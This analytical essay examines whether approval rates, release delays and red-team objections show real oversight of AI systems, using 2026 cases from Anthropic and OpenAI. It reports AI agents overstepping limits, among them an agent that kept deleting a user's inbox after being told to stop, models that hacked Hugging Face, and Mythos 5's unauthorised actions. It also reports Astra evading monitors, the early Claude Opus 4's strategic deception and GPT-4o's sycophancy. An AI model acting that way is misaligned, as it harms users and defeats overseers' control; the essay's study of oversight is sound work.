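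A common proposal for reducing approval fatigue is to show people fewer, more important prompts. Yan's experiment gives this limited support. In a second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and sent people the other ten, seven of which were overreach. This group blocked 53.9 per cent of the overreach, no better than the people who reviewed everything. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Overall, they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who reviewed every action, despite seeing fewer prompts. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so asking users whether they feel in charge wouldn't reveal the difference in how much overreach they blocked.

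These sessions took only a few minutes, so they can't show how fewer prompts would affect someone tired after a day of approvals.

Anthropic published the 1,053-tester study in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans, so it had an interest in the result. It also defined what counted as clearly dangerous. This doesn't make the counts wrong, and small flaws in the design could not explain a gap of 800 to 6. But the study may have used commands that the check handles especially well.

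Anthropic's earlier account of auto mode describes a harder test. The mode's check first runs a quick filter that leans towards blocking, then examines more carefully whatever the filter flags. Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's work and on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone dangerously beyond its instructions.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
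|---|---|---|
| Quick filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage makes the check more lenient, which makes it much less annoying but also less safe. The test included only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

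Employees had refused some of these 52 actions during the original sessions, so in those cases a person had caught what the check might miss. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The software developer Simon Willison agreed that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but pointed out that it would have let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through.

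### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a company's live database, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

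This comparison has the advantage of using real projects, but its percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 60 in each contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 950 manual sessions and 2,500 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the results would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. This could happen if blocked commands made auto mode sessions look more suspicious. The opposite bias is also possible, and would make the percentages understate auto mode's advantage.

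Users also chose their mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different projects or better backups. To show that auto mode prevents harm, Anthropic would need to report harm per session or per action across all sessions, and ideally assign the mode at random. The change of default in August partly substitutes for random assignment, since many users moved to auto mode without choosing it. Anthropic could compare harm on those users' projects before and after the switch.

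The announcement also cites Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode. About 10 per cent of its sessions since mid-May had included at least one blocked action, and Anthropic called this evidence that the check was "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks".

The check's mistakes alone could produce a figure like that. If it wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, as in Anthropic's staff data, and its mistakes are independent, then a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one block. Gusto could therefore have seen the same figure even if its agents had never tried anything dangerous. If such a figure were enough to show real oversight, the manual approvals that Anthropic describes as reflexive would also count as real oversight, because at a refusal rate of 3 per cent, a session with only four prompts has an 11 per cent chance of including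 a refusal.

To support the claim, Gusto would need to have engineers judge how many of a random sample of blocked actions should have been blocked. Mixing in a sample of allowed actions, without telling the engineers which were which, would help show what the check had missed. The company would also need to look at what happened after each block, because the agent might have found a safe alternative, reached the same harmful result another way, or wasted an hour on a task that was already fine.

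Anthropic's examples from its own staff are more informative than Gusto's percentage because they describe what the check blocked. In one, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. But Anthropic picked these examples, so they don't show how many of the check's other blocks were justified.

Auto mode will also make future human rejection rates hard to compare with the 3 per cent. It has since become the usual starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Users in auto mode still see a few prompts, such as those required by their own rules or shown after the check has blocked three actions in a row. If users reject a larger share of these, it may be because the prompts are more serious rather than because users are paying more attention.

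### Interrupting instead of approving

People can also let an agent run and stop it when something looks wrong. In the *Let the Agent Do It?* survey, 69 per cent of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop their agents, and 40 per cent said they sometimes let an agent run with little monitoring. The approval log records these interventions as refusals only if a permission prompt is open at the time.

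Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of their sessions, and highly experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. A summary of the study, also titled *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, reports that interruptions rose from 5 to 9 per cent of turns over a similar range of experience, where a turn is the work that follows a user's message. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop checking each step and intervene when it matters. If so, their approval logs would look increasingly ceremonial even though they were still supervising the agent through these interventions.

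The evidence for that is mixed. The Decoder reported the same study under the heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", and a rise of four percentage points fits both that reading and Anthropic's. The rate per turn could also rise because turns get longer. For example, someone who interrupts 5 per cent of five-minute turns steps in once every 100 minutes, while someone who interrupts 9 per cent of ten-minute turns does so slightly less often, about once every 111 minutes.

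The shift to automatic approval may not reflect growing trust, either. Anthropic notes in the study, as reprinted by The Greek Courier, that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some users may simply have switched to the settings they preferred. People who stay with a product for hundreds of sessions may also have differed from other users at the start.

A count of interruptions has the same weakness as a count of refusals. A user might interrupt because the agent is about to delete a database or because they dislike its choice of font. An interruption can also come too late or fail to stop the agent. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. To be evidence of oversight, a record of interruptions would need to include what the agent was doing, whether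 it stopped, and whether the damage had already happened. It would also need to include harmful actions that nobody interrupted.

Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic about what experience does to people. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who delegate work to an agent get out of practice at it and so lose the ability to notice mistakes. The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of automation* (1983), which argued that automation leaves operators with the rare, difficult cases while weakening the skills they need to handle them. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas people overseeing an agent have to follow and authorise a chain of actions as it happens.

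They also worry about developers training agents on users' approvals. A tired user may approve a confident summary without checking it. If the developer counts that approval as a success, the agent can learn to write summaries that people approve easily, which makes the next bad action harder to notice. The approval rate would then rise as oversight got worse.

Mitchell and colleagues' paper is a position paper that draws on other people's research, and neither Anthropic study settles the question. The drop from 17 to 5 per cent happened within single sessions, so it can't show a lasting loss of skill. The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users still step in, but it doesn't show whether they have become better or worse at recognising trouble. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people take longer to review more complex actions and ask for more information when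 the stakes rise. An organisation could do this with its existing users, but it would have to record how long each prompt was open and what the user looked at before answering.

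## What do blocked and delayed AI releases show?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and the full board can delay a model's release until the company has dealt with safety concerns, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). In November 2025, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, saying its proceedings were confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

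Regulators in California and Delaware had just made oversight by Kolter's committee a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI adopt a new business structure. The committee is only partly independent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left it in 2024, but the three members other than Kolter also sit on OpenAI's board. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, told O'Brien that the commitments could matter a great deal or could be just "words on paper", and that nobody knew which yet.

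Kolter's silence doesn't suggest that the committee has never refused, because someone bound by confidentiality would give the same answer after five delays as after none. Customers can reasonably assume that a restaurant has a bad hygiene rating if it chooses not to display it, but not if every restaurant in town has agreed to keep its rating private.

Secrecy also makes announced blocks an unreliable measure of how often companies block releases. Suppose one company blocks five releases in a year and announces one of them, while another blocks one and announces it. Their public records look the same. Companies also rarely say how many releases their reviewers approved over the same period. Without full counts of both blocked and approved releases, outsiders can't calculate a veto rate.

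There are good reasons to keep some of this confidential. Committee members may speak more frankly in private, and a detailed account of why a model was dangerous could help attackers. A yearly total would reveal much less, although there are so few releases that people might guess which model the committee had stopped.

### Seven entries, or ten, or one

AI companies disclosed much more in 2026. These are the main cases in which a company or government stopped, restricted or slowed a model.

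| Date | What stopped or slowed | Who decided | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | General release of Claude Mythos Preview, which only cyber-defence partners could use | Anthropic | General release of Mythos-class models in June |
| 12 June | Access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government | The government withdrew its order on 30 June |
| 7 August | Development and release of Astra | OpenAI | Release on 3 September |
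| 18 August (disclosed) | Some reinforcement-learning training for two weeks, and the largest run for longer | OpenAI | The large run restarted on 28 August |
| About 1 September (disclosed) | Training of unreleased models for several weeks | Anthropic | An outside review of the incidents behind the pause |
| 29 September (reported) | Release of GPT-6.1 | OpenAI | A safety report on GPT-6.2 on 17 November |
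| 30 November (disclosed) | Pretraining of the next model for at least six weeks, some launches, and full internal use of one model | Anthropic | Pretraining due in January at the earliest |

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model learns by trial and error from rewards.

News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had paused in November. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a six-week delay to a model's public release. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also led with releases. But ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails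 in new essay*, said the company had delayed training. Nolan (2026) referred to a release pause in the headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, but to a training delay in the text.

All of them were describing *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026). The six weeks apply to pretraining, which Anthropic moved from November to January, so the model that some headlines described as held back from the public didn't exist yet. A LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, includes the relevant paragraph in full (StanislavKrym, 2026).

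Amodei announced two other holds in a passage that Johnson quotes. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. It had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei gave no fixed length for either hold in that passage.

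GPT-6.1 is hard to classify for a different reason. On 29 September, Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that OpenAI had pulled the model, and seven weeks later the company published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). This was a conditioned release if GPT-6.2 is essentially GPT-6.1 with its problems fixed, but a veto of GPT-6.1 if GPT-6.2 is a different model.

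The total therefore depends on which holds are counted. The table lists ten separate holds, and five of them were on public releases. Only one came from a party clearly outside the developer.

### Who said no?

When a company's management delays its own model, it is both applicant and reviewer. The decision may be sensible, and management may give up a lot by making it, but it can lift the delay whenever it likes. An overseer's veto is stronger evidence of real oversight because the overseer can block a release that management wants. Nothing that OpenAI or Anthropic disclosed in 2026 clearly shows an overseer doing this.

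In its August and September posts about Astra, OpenAI attributes the slowdown to internal evaluations and expert assessments, and doesn't mention Kolter's committee. The committee may have insisted on the delay in private, agreed to it or only heard about it. OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, also describes a Safety Advisory Group that recommends safeguards, but the group's members are OpenAI's own leaders.

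Astra is still the best-documented case, because a published rule applied to it before anyone knew how the model would perform. Under the framework, if a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and paused internal Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*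 reported that the framework required the slowdown. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about its plans.

The two summer training pauses followed failures. OpenAI's came after models in an internal test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic's came after two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Pausing to fix a problem that has already caused harm is better than carrying on, but it is little evidence of whether the company would have paused on a warning alone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step and that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc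 decisions.

### What a written trigger adds

Anthropic used to have a rule of this kind, a commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. According to Axios, the company rolled back that commitment in February 2026, when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the new policy, Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others pressed ahead without strong safeguards.

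That is a reasonable argument about whether a unilateral pause does any good. But outsiders could also have checked the company's behaviour against the commitment.

Suppose a company develops ten models and delays two. If it has no rule for when to delay a model, outsiders can't tell whether two is too many, too few or about right. If it has promised to delay any model that scores above a certain level until its safeguards pass a certain test, the two delays would mean very different things depending on how many models scored above that level.

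| Models above the threshold | Models above it that the company delayed | What outsiders could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The rule never applied |
| 2 | 2 | The company kept its rule both times |
| 5 | 2 | The company broke its rule three times |
| 3 | 0 | The company ignored its rule |

The trigger supplies the denominator missing from a bare count. It also makes a record of zero vetoes informative after far fewer releases than the 65 or so in the earlier calculation, because a single model that crosses the threshold and goes ahead without the promised safeguards shows a breach.

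A trigger has weaknesses if the company controls it. The company usually runs the tests, so it could test less thoroughly or interpret a borderline result generously. With Astra, OpenAI instead acted when it could not rule out the Critical level, and it confirmed that level more than three weeks later. A company can also set the threshold so high that nothing reaches it.

It can also change the rule. On 18 August, eleven days after the Astra warning, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company had just discovered that its policy didn't adequately address what models might do during training, and the controls it described that day went further than before, though the timing looks suspicious. Whatever OpenAI's motive, outsiders can compare delays under the old and new rules only if the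 company also reports which models would have triggered the old one.

Anthropic held back models or training several times after dropping its written commitment to pause, so it evidently didn't need the commitment to do so. But without it, nobody outside the company can identify a time when it should have paused and didn't.

### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that the company shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

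The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* infers that the government probably used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows the Commerce Department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The department has often used that power to stop sales of chip technology to particular customers in China, but using it to cut off every foreign national from a product was unprecedented.

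One reading of this episode is that oversight worked as it should. Bracy, citing The Wall Street Journal, writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about a jailbreak, a way around the models' safety controls. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to raise a false alarm. Officials considered the finding proof of a security problem, and one told Politico that the government turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. Anthropic then added safeguards, and the government withdrew the order after 18 days. On this reading, someone independent of the developer acted on evidence about the model, the refusal took effect immediately, and the model was safer when it returned.

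Anthropic, by contrast, described the problem as "a narrow potential jailbreak" and said that less capable models from other companies could do the same things. It argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would halt nearly all new models. Close to 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote in an open letter that Anthropic's models were good at finding software flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order had taken tools away from defenders without a real risk to justify it.

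Just Security notes that the Department of War had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, which led some people to speculate that the government was targeting the company. If it was, the order had more to do with the company than with its models' capabilities.

The order meets the requirement that a refusal be binding, since hundreds of millions of people lost access. The decision must also depend on whether the case is bad, and one secret order can't establish that. The best test would be to try the same jailbreak on comparable models from other companies. If it worked equally well on them and the government did nothing, Anthropic's complaint would be hard to answer. If it worked only on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or gave much more dangerous results there, the order would look justified.

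How the dispute ended doesn't settle the question either. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it wasn't clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, which suggests that the new safeguards mattered. They may also have let both sides end the dispute without embarrassment.

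Anthropic relaunched Fable 5 with new classifiers to block more cybersecurity tasks, and agreed to give the government access to models before release. The classifiers also flagged some ordinary coding and debugging requests, which Anthropic sent to an older model, Opus 4.8. There is fairly good evidence that the order led the company to strengthen its safeguards, but much weaker evidence that the original risk justified shutting off both models.

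The order also calls Anthropic's own earlier delay into question. Constantin (2026) reports in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* that the company first had Mythos-class models in February but waited until June to release them generally, when stronger cyber safeguards were in place. The government found those safeguards inadequate almost at once. Either Anthropic ended its delay too early or the government set too high a standard, and a count of delays would not distinguish between the two.

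By November, Amodei was arguing that the government should be able to block both releases and internal training, under a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports this power but thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. A published process would still help by letting people see what the dispute was about.

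### What the delays cost

A delay is better evidence of restraint when it hurts the company commercially, since a company that didn't care about safety would be unlikely to accept the loss. Amodei has made this argument. In October, he listed the Mythos restriction among nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially, and wrote that it had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Constantin. Anthropic said the same month that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so the lead was temporary. But Anthropic would have needed some of the four months between February and June anyway, to test the model and prepare it for release.

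OpenAI also said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its expanded monitoring used computing power equal to about 20 per cent of the work being monitored. Outsiders might find this substantial, continuing expense easier to verify than a claim about lost months.

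There is more disagreement about how much Anthropic's November delay mattered. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland, whose AI Futures Project models the pace of AI development, estimated that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. The estimates differ so much mainly because they measure different things. A company can start one training run six weeks late while its researchers keep improving methods and existing models, so most progress stays on schedule.

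Lifland expected a larger effect from another measure in the same essay, Anthropic's plan to try waiting 14 days before using a significantly better model to help develop later ones. Lifland's model suggests that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These are uncertain projections from someone who favours a much longer pause, but they show how a hold that lasts longer and gets more publicity can have a smaller effect.

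### A pause that pays

Anthropic had been a public company for eleven days when Amodei announced the pretraining delay. Its shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened, according to Nolan, and finished the day up 15.9 per cent, according to ABC News.

If investors reward a pause, a company has a reason to announce one whether or not it cares about safety. Suppose a careful company would announce a delay 60 per cent of the time, whether delays raised or lowered its value. A careless one would do so 10 per cent of the time if delays lowered its value and 50 per cent if they raised it. The careful company would then be 6 times as likely as the careless one to announce a delay in the first case, but only 1.2 times as likely in the second. These percentages are invented, but with any similar set, an announcement is weaker evidence of care when investors reward delays.

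Still, one day's trading is limited evidence. Rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption had circulated over the weekend, and some investors may have been buying because the company's models seemed so powerful. Judging Anthropic's motives also requires knowing what it expected when it decided on the delay. Amodei's essay says the delay ran from November, so the company had presumably made the decision before seeing how investors would react. It might have expected them to be pleased, or feared they would be displeased.

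Amodei would probably regard a reward from investors as a success. His "race to the top" strategy relies on what he calls "market-like forces" to spread responsible practices to other companies. If that works, more companies will pause, and each pause will be weaker evidence of the motives of the company that announces it. A pause could still reduce risk, for example if the company improves its security, even if it does so to please shareholders.

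Amodei said the decision was meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. He said no incident had prompted it. According to Nolan, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, away from the teams that build its models. Moving so many experienced people is harder to do for show than rescheduling a training run, if they stay in their new jobs.

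Critics had reasons for doubt. Earlier in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, so the announcement had obvious value for its reputation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a short-term disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances in ways that are hard to see from outside. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway, in which case it would have given up almost nothing by delaying.

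### What changed during the delay, and who checked?

OpenAI published the most detailed account of how it used its time. It isolated risky work from the internet, tightened access to its systems and extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56 per cent of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried to.

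These improvements are large, but they are relative to an older model, so they don't show what the delay achieved. Some or all of the improvement could have come from training that OpenAI had completed before 7 August or had planned anyway. Comparing Astra's results from 7 August and 3 September would come much closer to showing the effect of those 27 days.

One result got worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. Monitoring was one of the main protections that OpenAI had strengthened during the delay. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this result when it could have reported only the improvements. But the result also shows why the claim "we delayed the release and improved the safeguards" is too vague to audit.

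OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. These outside evaluators checked some of Astra's behaviour before or around the time of its release. OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were good enough, and nothing in its announcements suggests that either evaluator could have stopped the launch.

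Both companies also asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, to review the incidents that led to their summer training pauses. According to Nolan, Anthropic had built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape its test environment and had cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. An outside review can help establish whether such changes address the cause of the incidents, but it wouldn't necessarily show whether the pauses lasted long enough.

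Anthropic's November delay should be easier to check than most, because METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have evaluators inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models, as Johnson reports. If that access extends to planning documents and computing records, the evaluators could see when Anthropic had scheduled the pretraining run and what its computers did instead. Those records would show whether the delay was an ordinary gap between stages of training, as the commenter suspected.

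They would also need to know what Anthropic has to achieve before it starts. Amodei wrote that the next generation of models required a higher standard of security and alignment than Anthropic had met, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was "not satisfied" with its progress by January. He set no measurable condition in that passage. If Anthropic gave the evaluators one now in writing, they could check in January whether the company had met it or had only waited six weeks.

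## Do red-team objections show that oversight works?

Red teams, which may include employees, outside specialists or other AI models, try to make a system misbehave by giving it awkward requests or staged situations. Most of them, like the outside evaluators who tested Astra, advise on a release but don't appear to have the power to stop it.

An objection is weaker evidence of oversight than a veto because it shows that somebody looked and found a problem, but not that anybody acted on it. A company that ignores 50 objections has the same objection count as one that fixes the problem each time.

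### From report to retest

An objection can go through five stages. A tester raises it with someone responsible for the release. Someone records it in enough detail for others to check later. A person with authority over the release answers it, ideally in writing. If the company accepts the objection, it changes the model, the safeguards or the release plan. Someone then retests the system to see whether the problem is gone and whether the fix caused new ones.

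Some objections are wrong, and a company can reasonably respond with only a written explanation of why it disagrees. But if the record ends with the objection, nobody can tell whether the company considered and rejected it or ignored it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that without a process for tracking, fixing and verifying problems, red teaming is "merely a performative exercise". *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) says that AI red teams often have no explicit accountability mechanisms. The paper recommends copying traditional cybersecurity testing, where the organisation being tested also has duties, such as telling the red team what has happened to the flaws it reported.

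| Stage | GPT-4o update (2025) | Early Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Claude Code's permission check (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | Some testers said the model felt slightly off | Apollo Research advised against deployment | Apollo Research reported attacks that got through |
| Made public | After OpenAI withdrew the update | When Anthropic released the finished model | After the fixes |
| Answered | OpenAI overruled the testers | Anthropic largely agreed and named a cause | Anthropic accepted the recommendations |
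| Acted on | After release | Before release | Before the check became the default |
| Retested | No fix to test, because OpenAI restored the old version | By Anthropic, using other tests | By Apollo, using new attacks |

### The update that felt slightly off

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through review.

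OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. These testers were experienced staff who spend time with each new model before launch, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", so they weren't a red team in the strict sense. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of these impressions, but released it because users had responded well. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

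The favourable evidence from users was weaker than it looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it uses the same kind of rating to judge new versions in user trials. A model that has learned to please people will probably do well in a trial that measures whether people are pleased. The testers were using a different standard, so their unease deserved more weight than if they had used the same one.

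It is still hard to say how much weight OpenAI should have given the testers' complaint at the time. "Slightly off" gives an engineer very little to fix. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and the company hasn't said how testers felt about the others. The complaint would have been easy to discount if testers had complained about every update, but a strong warning if they had complained only about this one.

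OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch. It also promised to block launches based on testers' impressions, even when the numbers look good. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Checking whether the promise has made a difference would require a list of later launches that testers objected to and what OpenAI did about each.

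### Advice against deploying Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and advised against deploying it "either internally or externally". Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card, the safety report released with it in May 2025.

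Ranking companies by published objections would have penalised Anthropic for publishing this one. It would have favoured a company that released a model without a system card, because there would have been no objections to count. Fortune (2025) reported that Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for releasing models with late or missing system cards.

Anthropic agreed with much of what Apollo had found, and thought the main cause was that the early version obeyed harmful instructions in its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). Anthropic then found it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system prompts. The fix took several kinds of additional training. One of Anthropic's own tests included posing as a medical advice app that sold sham products. The early versions complied almost every time in that test, while the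 final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

But nobody reran Apollo's tests on the final model. Based on similar scenarios it ran itself, Anthropic believed the model would now behave roughly like others already in use. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it a strange choice not to bring Apollo back, but thought companies that admitted no risks were far worse.

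A retest might have found other faults as well as remnants of the original one. *Notes on Claude 4 system card*, a LessWrong post, points out that one glaring problem can hide subtler ones, because testers may blame the glaring one for everything they see. With the early version's obedience fixed, Apollo would have had a better chance of noticing any deception with a different cause.

It is also unclear how much effect Apollo's objection had. Anthropic wrote that Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had already seen, so the company might have made the same fixes anyway. Dated records could show which fixes Anthropic had begun before Apollo reported. Without such records, a company can count any improvement that follows an objection as a response to it.

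### A retest with unseen attacks

In 2026, Apollo Research spent two weeks testing auto mode, the check that approves or blocks Claude Code's actions in place of the user. Apollo inserted artificial harmful actions into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those the check approved. *Red-teaming auto mode* (Apollo Research, 2026) states that Apollo paired each weakness with a recommendation and that Anthropic implemented the recommendations. Most of the changes gave the check more information, such as whether a code repository was public.

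Apollo then tried a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Anthropic reports that auto mode now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

The combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had seen while making its changes, so the result on the unseen attacks is fairer. Anthropic doesn't give a miss rate for the unseen attacks alone. If auto mode had originally missed 12 per cent of them too, it would have missed 120 in every 1,000. After the changes, it would still have missed about 60 of those, plus about 18 of the 880 it used to catch, which a retest limited to the old failures would not have shown. The total would be 78, or about 8 per cent.

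Of the three cases, this is the best evidence that an objection led to an improvement. But some of the gain could have come from auto mode becoming stricter overall, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it also began to block more harmless actions. Anthropic warns that 7 per cent isn't the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. Both companies also had reasons to present the exercise as a success. Anthropic was about to make auto mode the default, and Apollo was inviting other developers to take part in similar tests.

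The permission check was also easier to fix and retest than Claude Opus 4. Apollo notes that developers can update such checks separately from their models, so testing doesn't have to fit around a launch date. A company that handles objections well when the fix is easy may handle them differently when the fix would delay its main product.

### Objections from staff

Employees can object to a release without belonging to a red team. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

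Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who might have represented hundreds of colleagues or very few. The companies also hadn't released the models in question, and if concerns like these were the reason, their oversight of releases was working. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company.

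But holding back a release doesn't address concerns about training or internal use. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

The largest collective statement by AI company employees in 2026 was "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July. It asked the US government to support an international effort to find ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. A copy of the list saved that day has 1,134 named and anonymous signatories (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), and the total soon passed 1,200.

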